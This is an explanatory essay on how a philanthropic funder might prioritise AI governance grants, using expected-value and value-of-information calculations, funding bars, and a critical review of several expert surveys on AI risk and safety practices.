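The usual argument for working on neglected problems is that returns diminish because people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks this is the norm for whole problem areas, but says returns might increase at very small scales and are more likely to do so within organisations. Governance projects are often that small, and many have thresholds. A bill that is two votes short achieves little, and inspectors can't use a half-finished chip monitor. If a prototype monitor costs $2 million and another donor has already given $1.5 million, the last $500,000 is worth far more than the first $500,000 was. Someone who applied the formula mechanically would still score the project lower because it is less neglected. The problem is milder when nobody knows where the threshold is, because any extra dollar might then be the one that reaches it.

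The formula also leaves out timing. Tractability can be high during the month a committee is considering a bill and close to zero for years afterwards, so an average over the decade is wrong at almost every moment. When Ash Carter briefed the senators on Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991, they took about three to four weeks to build a consensus, according to Senator Nunn's recollection, which Muehlhauser quotes. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had already funded the task force behind Carter's report. A funder who waited for the opportunity to arise before commissioning the research would probably have missed it.

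Interventions can also be substitutes or complements, as Dafoe argued in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020). Progress on managing competition between AI developers lowers the burden on technical safety work, and better verification technology could make global coordination easier. Suppose the chip monitor is worth nothing without an agreement, the preparatory work for an agreement is worth 1 unit without a monitor, and the two together are worth 6. The monitor is then worth 5 units if somebody funds the preparatory work and nothing if nobody does, so no single score for it can be right. The foundation has to compare packages of interventions, and it should ask other funders what they plan to fund.

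Sign uncertainty is probably the most serious difficulty. The formula starts from the good that solving a problem would do, so anyone who uses it has already assumed that success is good. Muehlhauser gave the example of broadly accelerating AI development. This might reduce risk, because faster economic growth makes politics less zero-sum, or raise it, because people would have less time to develop and test safeguards. If it raises risk, an important, tractable and neglected way to accelerate AI would be unusually harmful.

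Neglectedness can even be a reason for caution. 80,000 Hours warns that it is a good sign only when others are neglecting the area for bad reasons. If four well-informed funders have turned down a proposal because they thought it would backfire, the proposal is highly neglected, but a fifth funder should be more worried about it. Muehlhauser wrote in 2020 that he had met sign uncertainty (doubt about whether a grant would do good or harm) more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other areas, including technical alignment grants.

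### How beliefs about AI change the ranking

Much of the uncertainty about individual interventions comes from uncertainty about AI itself. Dafoe described three perspectives on how advanced AI might develop, and each directs attention to different work.

| Perspective | What AI is like | Where attention should go |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One or a few systems far surpass people, perhaps after rapid self-improvement | The groups most likely to build such a system: their safety expertise, culture, organisation and infrastructure |
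| AI ecology | Many different systems, some like agents and others like services or corporations, surpass people between them | A wider range of safety and governance problems, with more collaboration between fields |
| General-purpose technology | AI spreads through society as steam power, electricity and computers did | Existing institutions, and effects on labour, surveillance, military power and nuclear stability |

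From the superintelligence perspective, it is natural to look for the person who could have prevented a disaster just before it happened, such as an engineer who should have run another test. The other two perspectives draw attention to what Dafoe called structural risks, for which it is hard to blame anyone in particular. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, and no single inventor or manufacturer could have averted them by being more careful. Similarly, AI might make nuclear war more likely by improving sensors and cyberweapons, even if no system malfunctions.

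If the foundation strongly believes the superintelligence perspective, chip monitoring and protecting algorithms look more valuable, because only a few developers matter and stopping them in time might be decisive. The ecology perspective favours the reporting law, because regulators would need to notice harms that arise between systems with different owners. The general-purpose perspective favours the fellowship, provided it recruits people who know about nuclear command or labour markets as well as people who know about AI. These are rough tendencies, since a reporting law would also be useful for watching a single dominant developer.

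The perspectives are compatible, and Dafoe stressed that someone who worries mainly about superintelligence still has reasons to care about the others. Politics and economics will shape the world in which a superintelligence appears, and an indirect cause can be the better target, just as policies that reduce smoking can do more against cancer than investing in chemotherapy. The point is fair, but nearly every social problem affects how competently governments handle AI, so the same reasoning can easily justify almost anything, and a funder would want to know how large the effect is.

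Forethought's more recent *The first type of transformative AI?* considers how priorities depend on which transformation comes first. On one path, a "silent" intelligence explosion, AI systems rapidly improve AI while the main decision-making institutions remain much as they are today. Preparing to automate safety research then looks especially important, preparing for a coordinated slowdown may be worth trying, and it makes more sense to leave preparation for other transformations until superintelligent AI can help. On another path, AI greatly speeds up economic growth before anyone can build artificial general intelligence, so these priorities don't apply as readily.

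In 2020, Dafoe concluded that the field needed a broad and diverse portfolio, because he saw value in all three perspectives and great uncertainty about which dynamics would matter most. He wanted the field to become closely connected to computer science, social science and policymaking rather than isolated from them. Events since then haven't settled which dynamics matter most. The agents that flooded RubyGems fit the ecology perspective fairly well, while September's agreement to pace the frontier suggests that a handful of companies still have a great deal of control.

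Dafoe thought that a diverse portfolio made prioritising harder and more important. Someone who gives some weight to nearly every subject has to decide how much each deserves, which takes more comparisons than giving most subjects zero weight.

### A worked example

This example is invented, with numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. The foundation can spend its $2 million on option A, a modest reporting law, or option B, a campaign for strict international controls on AI chips. There are two scenarios. In the concentrated scenario, a few developers get far ahead, and limiting chips is the way to restrain them. In the dispersed scenario, powerful AI needs few chips, and the controls mainly antagonise governments whose cooperation is needed for something else.

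| Option | Concentrated scenario (probability 0.3) | Dispersed scenario (probability 0.7) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +2 | 2.0 |
| B | +12 | −3 | 1.5 |

An option's expected value is the average of its results, weighted by their probabilities:

- A: 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.0
- B: 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × (−3) = 3.6 − 2.1 = 1.5

So A is better, but only narrowly. If p is the probability of the concentrated scenario, B is worth 12p − 3(1 − p) = 15p − 3. A is worth 2, so B is better whenever p is above one third. The probability of 0.3 might have come from a survey of experts, and few people could confidently say it should be 0.30 rather than 0.35.

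Suppose the foundation could learn for certain, before choosing, which scenario is coming. It would pick B in the concentrated scenario and A in the dispersed one, for an expected value of 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2 = 5.0. Without the information, it would pick A and get 2.0. The difference, 3.0, is the value of perfect information, and it is the most that any study of this question could add to the expected value of the foundation's choice.

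Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a study identifies the right scenario 80% of the time, whichever scenario is true. Calculating its value takes four steps.

1. The study points to the concentrated scenario with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38. It points to the dispersed scenario the other 0.62 of the time.
2. If it points to the concentrated scenario, the probability of that scenario rises from 0.3 to 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.63. B is then worth (0.24 × 12 − 0.14 × 3) ÷ 0.38, or about 6.47. That is more than 2, so the foundation chooses B.
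3. If it points to the dispersed scenario, the probability of the concentrated one falls to 0.06 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.10. B is then worth (0.06 × 12 − 0.56 × 3) ÷ 0.62, or about −1.55, so the foundation chooses A and gets 2.
4. The expected value with the study is 0.38 × 6.47 + 0.62 × 2 = 2.46 + 1.24 = 3.7. Without the study it was 2.0, so the study is worth 1.7.

### When more strategy research is worth its cost

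The study has value only because it could change the foundation's decision. At 50% accuracy, it would be no better than a coin toss. At 53%, it would provide some information but still have no value here, because even a result in favour of the concentrated scenario would leave that scenario's probability below the one third needed to change the decision. The study starts to have value at about 54% accuracy. It is worth 0.4 at 60% and a little over 1 at 70%.

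An 80% accurate study could change the foundation's choice only if the foundation initially gave the concentrated scenario a probability between one ninth and two thirds. If it started at 5%, it would choose A whatever the study found, and if it started at 90%, it would choose B. Strategy research is therefore most useful to people who are close to indifferent between options with very different results. In its call for AI governance proposals, Coefficient Giving suggested an informal version of this test, which was to ask whether any of a project's most plausible outcomes would have concrete implications for strategy or policy.

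If benefits and harms scale with the money left after paying for the study, a $200,000 study leaves 90% of the budget and an expected value of 0.9 × 3.7 = 3.33, still well above 2. The foundation would break even on a study costing about 46% of its budget, or roughly $920,000. Few funders spend close to that share on deciding what to fund, though most of their decisions have less lopsided payoffs.

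Delay can also eliminate the gain from the study. This happens if waiting reduces the value of both options by 46%, or by about 40% once the $200,000 cost is included. Suppose the study takes a year and benefits build up evenly over the period in which they matter. If ten years of that period remain, waiting loses a tenth of the value and the study is well worth funding. If two years remain, waiting loses half the value, and the foundation should fund A now.

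The value of waiting also depends on which option would expire. If only B might disappear while the foundation waits, A remains as a fallback, so delay can reduce the study's value but can't make it negative. If A is certain to disappear because the legislature is about to vote, waiting means choosing later between B and nothing, which is worth 0.38 × 6.47 = 2.46 before paying for the study. That is only 0.46 more than funding A today, and a study costing a fifth of the budget would eliminate the difference. Often another choice is better than either, such as spending part of the money on A before the vote and keeping the rest until the study is done.

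Funders have become more concerned about delay as AI has advanced. Over the past year and a half, Coefficient Giving has been changing how it works so that it can act faster, because it thinks transformative AI may arrive soon. This urgency is a reason to prefer studies that take six weeks to studies that take two years, but a weaker reason to skip research on a proposal that might do serious harm. If the proposal does turn out to be harmful, acting quickly only brings the harm forward.

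The calculation leaves out some benefits of research. It counts one decision, while a good study may inform dozens of funders, and the people who do it learn things they can use later. Dafoe thought that roughly 80% of the value of AI governance research came from such assets rather than the written answers. He also predicted that any detailed plan for the international control of AI, written many years in advance, was almost guaranteed to fail, but that trying to write one would still be useful preparation. The calculation can also overstate the value of research, because it assumes that the foundation knows how accurate the study is and will act on the result. A study of the long-run effects of chip controls might be 80% or 55% accurate, and the foundation may not find out which for decades.

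### Three ways to choose

Most of the above assumes that the foundation wants to maximise expected value. The best argument for doing so is that good and bad luck tend to even out across a funder's many grants. An investor who takes big risks can go bankrupt, but Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* points out that philanthropists face no equivalent, so they can take bigger risks for greater impact. The argument is weaker if the risky grants all depend on the same scenario, because ten grants like B would all do harm if the dispersed scenario came about.

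The best argument against this kind of estimate is that nobody knows the probabilities. In the example, changing a guess from 30% to 35% reverses the decision, and real cases involve many more guesses. 80,000 Hours accepts that different assumptions can greatly alter the result, and that people may do better with a broader qualitative analysis or plain common sense. For that reason, it doesn't simply follow its own scores.

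A cautious funder might instead look for an option that does acceptably in every scenario. If acceptable means a benefit of at least 1, A passes and B fails. This test doesn't require anyone to agree on a probability, which is a large advantage in a field where experienced people disagree about basic questions. It also protects against harms that would be hard to reverse, such as persuading a government that AI safety proposals are a trick to hold it back.

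However, the rule gives the same answer when the concentrated scenario is 90% likely and B's expected value is 10.5. Its answer also depends heavily on what counts as acceptable. Suppose the foundation wants to limit its worst regret, meaning the furthest an option could fall short of the best choice. A could fall short by 10, in the concentrated scenario, and B by only 5, in the dispersed one, so the foundation would choose B. Somebody also has to decide which scenarios to include. Anyone with enough imagination can describe a scenario in which a reporting law backfires, and a funder who takes every such scenario seriously will fund nothing.

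The foundation could also split its money. If it puts 60% into A and 40% into B, and the results scale with the spending, it gets 6 in the concentrated scenario and 0 in the dispersed one. The expected value is 1.8, so it gives up 0.2 to avoid any chance of net harm, which some people would think worthwhile.

Splitting money between options can even raise expected value when returns diminish. Suppose the first $1 million spent on A yields 1.4 and the second 0.6, while the first $1 million spent on B has an expected yield of 1.0 and the second 0.5. Spending $1 million on each has an expected yield of 2.4, compared with 2.0 for spending $2 million on A. Coefficient Giving makes this argument for dividing its money among worldviews, and adds that working in several areas makes it easier to redirect resources when its views change. Its main argument is that some moral outlooks can't be compared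 on a single scale. That argument applies less to the foundation choosing between the reporting law and the chip controls, since both are meant to prevent the same catastrophes.

Spreading resources works badly when projects need a minimum amount to succeed, since half the cost of a prototype may buy nothing. It also works badly when the projects oppose each other. Berger and Oehlsen report that Open Philanthropy funded many grantees who disagreed with one another, and regarded this as a strength. They mention two groups whose papers pointed to opposite answers on whether language models raise the risk of biological attacks. Funding both sides makes sense for research, because readers can compare the arguments, but it can be a waste for advocacy. A funder that pays one group to promote a licensing regime and another to oppose it may achieve very little.

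Much of the disagreement about diversification goes away once it is clear whose portfolio is being discussed. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who coordinate as a group should work out the group's ideal allocation and move towards it according to their comparative advantage. AI governance as a field should almost certainly have people working on all three of Dafoe's perspectives. A foundation with $2 million is a small part of that field, and it will often do more good by filling one gap well, especially one that larger funders can't fill or have overlooked, than by copying the whole portfolio in miniature. It should still be careful with options that might backfire, because a badly timed campaign can do damage out of proportion to its budget.

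### Funding thresholds and the chance of harm

Large funders set a minimum return per dollar, or "bar", and fund what clears it. They rarely compare every pair of proposals. The best-developed example is in global health, where Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) sets the bar for its health and wellbeing grants at about 1,000x. Each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or help save years of healthy life at $100 each.

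A grant can meet a funder's cost-effectiveness bar even if it is unlikely to succeed. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness*, which still gives the older bar of 2,000x, treats a near-certain return of 3,000x and a 10% chance of 30,000x as equally fundable. It calls the second kind of grant hits-based giving. This tolerance for failure suits advocacy and research, where most projects achieve little, but it extends only to failures that have no effect, not to those that cause harm.

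Muehlhauser shows the difference with two hypothetical grants of $1 million. The first has a 40% chance of creating 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of no impact. Its expected value is 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 each. The second has the same 40% chance of success, but a 40% chance of no impact and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. It is twice as likely to do good as harm, but its expected value is only 40 − 20 = 20 units, at $50,000 each. If the bar were a maximum of $40,000 per unit, the first grant would pass and the second would fail. A $1 million grant with the same 40% chance of success could have at most a 15% chance of doing that much harm and still pass.

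However, a funder's bar can change with the amount of money it expects to have. GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, sets its threshold where it expects to be able to fund everything above it. In 2026 it lowered the threshold from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times because it expected more money. Coefficient Giving halved its health bar from 2,000x to 1,000x in July 2026, mainly because it expected more future giving. Both changes mean that more good programmes get funding. In a field with a lot of sign uncertainty, relaxing the bar also means accepting a higher risk of harm. If Muehlhauser's imaginary funder became richer and relaxed its bar from $40,000 to $80,000 per unit, it would accept a 27.5% chance of backfiring instead of 15%, although nobody had learned anything new about the grant.

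For AI governance, the stated criteria are qualitative. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals promised to fund applications that seemed promising enough to clear its "general funding bar", but attached no number to it. Assessors considered applications as a whole, including:

- whether the project had a plausible strategy for reducing catastrophic risk
- the applicant's record and strategic judgement
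- whether the applicant had identified the main ways the project could fail or do harm, and could rank them
- whether the budget was reasonable, counting costs to other people such as evaluators' time

First grants were typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years, with renewal, possibly at a larger scale, after more evidence of success. Starting small makes sense when it is unclear whether a team can deliver. It helps less with sign uncertainty, because two years of a well-run project may show that officials read its reports but not whether the resulting policy makes the world safer.

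A numerical bar would probably give false precision here, and there is no agreed unit for it, but the reasoning behind bars still applies to strategy research. Suppose Muehlhauser's funder could learn from a study in advance whether the risky grant would backfire. The funder would then avoid the harm, and the expected value would rise from 20 units to 40. At a bar of $40,000 per unit, the extra 20 units are worth $800,000. At $80,000, they are worth $1.6 million, which is more than the grant. As more money comes into AI governance and bars fall, funders should be willing to pay more to find out which of their grants might do harm, provided they can find out before deciding.

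## Using expert surveys to set priorities

The foundation's choice between a reporting law and chip controls depended on whether the probability of one scenario was above or below a third, and its staff may have little idea which. They could ask people who know more. Surveys are quick compared with most research, and since 2022 researchers have run several on AI governance and neighbouring subjects. Most of the results, however, can't be used to rank what to fund.

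### Designing a survey

Researchers first have to decide whom to survey, and the right choice depends on the question. An engineer can judge whether a chip monitor would resist tampering, but may know little about whether a legislature would pay for inspectors. People in different jobs have different concerns. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which covers survey waves from 2022 and 2023, reports that 80% of local policymakers supported stricter data privacy rules and 76% supported retraining for people at risk of losing their jobs to automation. A panel of AI safety researchers would probably have put other policies first.

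The wording of the options matters just as much. "Companies should report safety incidents" could mean a voluntary note to a database or a legal duty backed by fines, and someone might support one and oppose the other. A good option specifies who would do what, and roughly when. It should also mention the cost, since almost any safety measure looks attractive when its cost is left out. Detailed options take longer to read, though, so researchers can ask about fewer of them.

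The usual scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", is easy to use, but people can agree with everything. Researchers can force a trade-off by asking people to rank the options, pick a few favourites or divide 100 points among them, though these methods all take more effort.

Averages can hide disagreement, so researchers should also report how much respondents disagree. If "strongly disagree" counts as −2 and "strongly agree" as 2, a proposal averages 1 when everyone somewhat agrees with it, but also when three quarters of respondents strongly agree and a quarter strongly disagree. A funder who worries about doing harm should be much more cautious about the divided result, and should find out why a quarter of respondents disagree.

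Survey results also go out of date. When conditions change, it is worth putting the same core questions to as many of the original respondents as possible. If the panel is different, nobody can tell whether a difference in the results means that experts have changed their minds.

### Intermediate goals in 2022

The survey closest to the foundation's problem is Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, from October and November 2022. Rethink Priorities invited 229 people it believed were knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist perspective, and 107 (47%) responded. They said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and which other goals they would add. They also described their theory of victory, estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, and said when they expected transformative AI.

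This combination of questions is sensible because asking about funding is closer to a funder's decision than asking whether a goal is desirable, and the other answers could help explain disagreements. If the people who favour a goal expect transformative AI within ten years and those who oppose it expect to wait fifty, their disagreement is probably about timing, and better forecasts might reduce it. If both groups expect the same timing, they must disagree about something else, such as whether governments would cooperate.

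The public announcement doesn't show which of the 53 goals respondents favoured, because the ratings are only in the summary that comes with a policy on sharing.

The survey also dated quickly. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. A member of the Rethink Priorities team later wrote that its release and other events had greatly changed what work there was to do, partly by opening policy windows, and that readers might notice odd omissions. The team member still considered the report a good second-level introduction to the field, and knew of two training programmes that had put it on their reading lists. That seems reasonable, because a list of goals can stay useful long after the ratings are out of date. But a funder in 2026 shouldn't base a grant on ratings from before ChatGPT.

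### Why agreement isn't a ranking

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues at GovAI surveyed experts on what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They invited 92 experts from such companies, academia and civil society, and 51 (55%) responded in April and May 2023. Respondents rated 50 statements on a scale from −2 to 2, and the team published the ratings in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023).

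On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement and 4.6% disagreed. The overall average rating was 1.39. Agreement reached 98% for several practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models and external red teams, which try to make a model misbehave. Even the least popular practice, notifying other developers before releasing a powerful model, had an average rating of 0.4.

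These results show that the practices had broad support among the people who answered. They are much weaker evidence about which to pursue first, because respondents could strongly agree with every practice without having to choose between them. "Strongly agree" also measures confidence that a company should do something, not how much good it would do. Suppose one practice would certainly cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1%, while another has an even chance of cutting it by 10% or achieving nothing. The certain one may well get the higher rating, although the expected reduction in risk from the other is 50 times as large.

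Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording also raised agreement. They chose it to identify practices with broad support that others could then make concrete. Respondents also answered quickly. The median time for the whole survey was 11 minutes, with about 45 statements to rate, which leaves roughly 15 seconds per statement.

The less popular statements are in some ways more informative. The statement that drew the most disagreement (16.2%) was that companies should avoid releasing models much more capable than any existing ones. Company staff rated notifying a government before releasing a powerful model 0.5 on average, while academics rated it 1.5. With 25 respondents from companies and 13 from academia, this difference wasn't statistically significant, but someone drafting a law on notification would want to know what worried the company staff.

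Some of the practices were already company policy in 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all used red teams and were working on tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI had begun paying people who reported security flaws. Incident reporting, which averaged 1.7, is the clearest example of a practice that has since become law. The EU and California now require it, but more narrowly than the statement, which covered near misses as well as accidents and called for companies to inform one another as well as governments. Experts had agreed on the principle without having to define an incident, which has turned out to be the hard part.

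Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, addressed part of this problem by making experts choose. They asked 76 experts about 27 measures that developers could take against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The experts rated how effective each measure would be and also picked their top ten as a combination. Between 70% and 91% agreed that incident reporting would be effective, depending on the risk, and it was one of three measures that stood out for appearing in more than 40% of the combinations. That threshold is only slightly above chance, since each measure would appear in about 37% of combinations if the experts picked ten at random.

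This supports the foundation's reporting law less strongly than it may seem to. Uuk and colleagues list as a limitation the assumption that measures would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators, and these are the conditions the foundation is least sure of.

### Scoring research by its promise

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, set out to produce an actual ranking. They covered technical research on AI reliability and security, left out governance, and divided the subject into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated the areas they knew on two scales from 1 to 5:

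- Importance: agreement that solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage
- Tractability: agreement that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress

An area's "promise" is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the maximum is 25. Naming a sum and a deadline makes the question much more like a funder's decision. The question also partly covers neglectedness, since respondents judge an extra $10 million on top of what others already spend.

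The top area was forecasting which new capabilities emerge as models get larger. Its score was 21.25, the product of its average ratings for importance (5.00) and tractability (4.25). But only three people rated its importance, and four its tractability. If one of the three had rated its importance 4 instead of 5, its score would have fallen to about 19.8 and it would have ranked third. A rating of 3 would have put it sixth. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to score. O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional and ask readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many. They also state that their top 15 includes only areas that averaged at least 4 on both scales, but two of the 15 averaged less than that on tractability, with 3.86 and 3.50.

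Multiplying the ratings is also a problem because it treats "agree" (4) as worth twice as much as "disagree" (2), although respondents only said whether they agreed with a sentence. Two areas with similar scores could easily differ tenfold in how much good the money would do.

Patterns across many areas are more trustworthy than individual ranks. Every area involving interactions between AI systems ranked in the top 30, which adds to the case for putting this topic on the foundation's list. The survey is also relevant to the proposal to protect companies' algorithms. On average, respondents rated access control 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and the security of model weights 4.50 and 3.25. Each average is based on four ratings. If $10 million would achieve little in some of these areas, a foundation with $2 million should look for a narrower part of the problem.

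### The Delphi method

In an ordinary survey, respondents never find out why others disagree with them. The Delphi method tries to fix this by questioning a panel anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, the researchers show the panel the distribution of answers and the reasons given, and members can revise their answers. Anonymity should make it easier for people to change their minds and harder for a well-known member to dominate.

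For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed every round. The sector ratings that Hung and colleagues used match this panel and its 24 risks.

For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was within five years. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

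| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

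The severity scores are far too close to put these five in order. The differences between the scenarios are more interesting. The chance of catastrophe from competition falls by more than half, perhaps because the experts think competition is relatively easy to moderate. Saeri and colleagues note that the fall could have other explanations, such as efforts already under way. Their description of the pragmatic scenario was also short, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

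The probabilities look high. Even with pragmatic efforts, the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 70%. Saeri and colleagues didn't estimate this combined probability, and they expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated, which would lower it. They also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do, and that experts who rated only the risks in their own fields may have been especially worried about those risks.

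The experts didn't agree about priorities after three rounds. Ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible counted as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. The panel met this standard in 81% of the cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". When each expert named their top three concerns from the 24 risks, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists.

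For a funder, the main limitation is that Saeri and colleagues asked the panel to rate dangers but didn't ask which responses would work or what they would cost. A severe risk that nobody could reduce would therefore still rank near the top. They suggest a separate Delphi study of responses.

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) got closer to that with a Policy Delphi, a variant that aims to bring out the range of opinion rather than produce a consensus. In two rounds in 2024, 29 experts on European AI policy answered questions about how desirable, likely and important various policies were. In the first round, 86% thought robust global AI governance by the end of the decade was desirable, but only 28% thought it was likely. Both numbers matter for the foundation's proposal on an international agreement, but the foundation would still need to ask how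 much its money could change the likelihood.

The question format also affected the results. Several experts stressed the importance of citizen participation in their comments, but it came last when they had to rank it against other priorities. Respondents also said some rankings were hard because many options seemed equally important, so Ojanen and colleagues dropped ranking questions from the second round. In that round, 84% thought enforcement resources were important for keeping the EU's AI Act effective as technology changes, compared with 61% for a technology-neutral definition of AI. That is a good reason for the foundation to find out who would staff the office that receives incident reports.

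Despite its name, the study is probably better described as two linked surveys than as a Delphi. Only 12 of the 19 people in the second round had taken part in the first, and they saw its general findings rather than the detailed results.

### Who answers and who writes the options

Researchers usually find experts through people they already know. For *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a study of a tool for analysing AI policies, the experts came from the researchers' personal networks and from referrals by interviewees. Schuett and colleagues accept that their list probably favoured experts they knew. Saeri and colleagues recruited more widely, using a public form through which people could nominate themselves, but people who volunteer to answer questions about AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts. O'Brien and colleagues took it as a strong signal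 that 52 of their 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. That result is unsurprising, because they mainly invited people who had been first author on important papers in each area, and these people have an obvious reason to think their own area is promising.

Funders can also be part of the network. Of the 51 respondents to the GovAI survey, 33 agreed to be named, including Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky, both then at Open Philanthropy. For Open Philanthropy's grantmakers, the results were therefore partly their own opinions rather than outside advice. A survey of 50 people provides much less evidence if they formed their views from the same few essays than if they reached them independently.

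The survey options have a similar problem. Uuk and colleagues took many of their 27 measures from earlier work that included the GovAI survey, and one criterion for including a measure was whether experts had already recommended it for similar risks. Outside audits and risk assessments before release ranked near the top of both surveys. This is some evidence that they are good ideas, but it is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

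Respondents can't rate an option that nobody has listed. Schuett and colleagues asked respondents to suggest practices and received 50 new ones, as many as were in the survey. O'Brien and colleagues received 16 new research directions. These additions arrived too late for the other respondents to rate, so an important omission can look like a minor comment from one person. A researcher can reduce the problem by collecting suggestions in one round and ratings in a later one.

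### Polling and reasoning backwards

A more basic objection is that polling is the wrong way to find good intermediate goals. On this view, researchers should work backwards from an outcome such as survival and try hard to find flaws in the ideas that result. The most valuable discovery would be a goal or obstacle that nobody had thought of, and averaging opinions about familiar ones can't reveal it. Surveys might still help people learn what others in the field believe.

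The objection correctly identifies much of what surveys can't do. Votes for chip monitoring, however numerous, won't show whether a government would accept monitoring devices in its data centres. If respondents haven't thought about that question, a larger sample only gives a more precise average of their first impressions. Asking more people helps when their errors are independent and tend to cancel out, but the errors won't cancel if everyone has overlooked the same obstacle.

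But people who reason backwards can make mistakes, and they are often poor judges of their own arguments. Barnett and Scher concluded in favour of a worldwide halt, but someone with different beliefs about alignment could reason just as carefully and reach a different conclusion. A funder who has read only one such argument may not realise how many specialists reject one of its premises. A survey can show this if the researchers report the spread of answers and ask respondents for their reasons.

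Surveys can also widen the list of options when respondents suggest ideas that the survey left out. None of the 50 statements in the GovAI survey was about protecting whistleblowers, but a respondent suggested it. Uuk and colleagues included whistleblower protections the following year, and between 66% and 75% of their experts agreed that these would be effective, depending on the risk. It isn't clear that the suggestion led to the later question, but a funder who read the 2023 suggestions could have started looking into the idea a year earlier. Rethink Priorities listed broadening people's options and directing further research among the purposes of its own survey.

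So the two methods work better together, and a survey is most useful when it tests particular steps in an argument. For the reporting law, the foundation could list what has to go right: a workable definition, companies that comply, a regulator with enough staff, and officials who act on what they learn. It could then ask a dozen former regulators and company lawyers how likely each step is, and call the people whose answers differ most.

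## Dividing effort between research, people and policy work

Once the foundation knows which steps in the case for a reporting law are weakest, it has to decide what kind of help would strengthen them. Defining an incident takes research, the regulator needs staff, and officials have to care enough to act on the reports. People in the field have argued since at least 2017 about which of these is scarcest. The answer affects how a funder should split its money, because adding more of one may do little good while another is missing.

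### Research before policy

In 2017, the project manager of the Future of Humanity Institute's AI strategy programme argued that a lack of research was holding up almost everything else. The field's main questions were so vague and entangled that few people could make progress on them. For instance, whether a government should set up a national AI laboratory depends partly on whether doing so would start an arms race, which depends on how other countries would react and how fast the technology is moving. Somebody first had to do disentanglement research, which turns such questions into separate ones that others can study. Even a little progress would create work for dozens of other people.

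The argument also relied on the claim that mistakes are hard to undo. A legislature is unlikely to pass a law and then its opposite a few years later, and an arms race is easier to start than to stop. On this view, advocates should make only a few safe recommendations until the strategy was clear. Very few people seemed to be good at disentanglement, and the only reliable sign of talent was having done it well before. Anyone with that talent should start at once. Managers, administrators and a few kinds of specialist, such as experts on Chinese politics or international law, were also in demand. Most other people should build careers in government and elsewhere, so that they could act quickly when the time came.

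The post is now labelled "no longer endorsed", and its central prediction has held up badly. In 2021 Muehlhauser reported that several people, himself included, had spent years trying to clarify the strategy, and that it wasn't clear the field knew much more than before. The EU and California passed laws before that work was finished, and much of what people now know about incident reporting comes from reading those laws. It is doubtful that more disentangling beforehand would have uncovered the gaps found that way.

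The worry about early mistakes has proved more accurate, since the EU is still working around its AI Act's outdated definition of an incident.

### Too few people and too little clarity

In 2021, Muehlhauser described three shortages that made one another worse. He estimated that only a few thousand people were primarily longtermists, and far fewer of them had the skills for AI governance. Most of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants therefore supported people who, as far as he knew, didn't share that outlook. This was a problem because Open Philanthropy didn't know enough about which intermediate goals were worth pursuing. A funder that does know can pay anyone who pursues those goals well, whatever their outlook.

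Open Philanthropy would have found it hard to pay outsiders to clarify its goals, because how people approach a question usually depends on which outcomes they care about. A trade economist who studies export controls on chips will probably look at prices and market shares, while a funder worried about catastrophe wants to know whether the controls delay the most dangerous systems. Clearer goals would have let Open Philanthropy use more people, but it first needed more of the right people to help set those goals.

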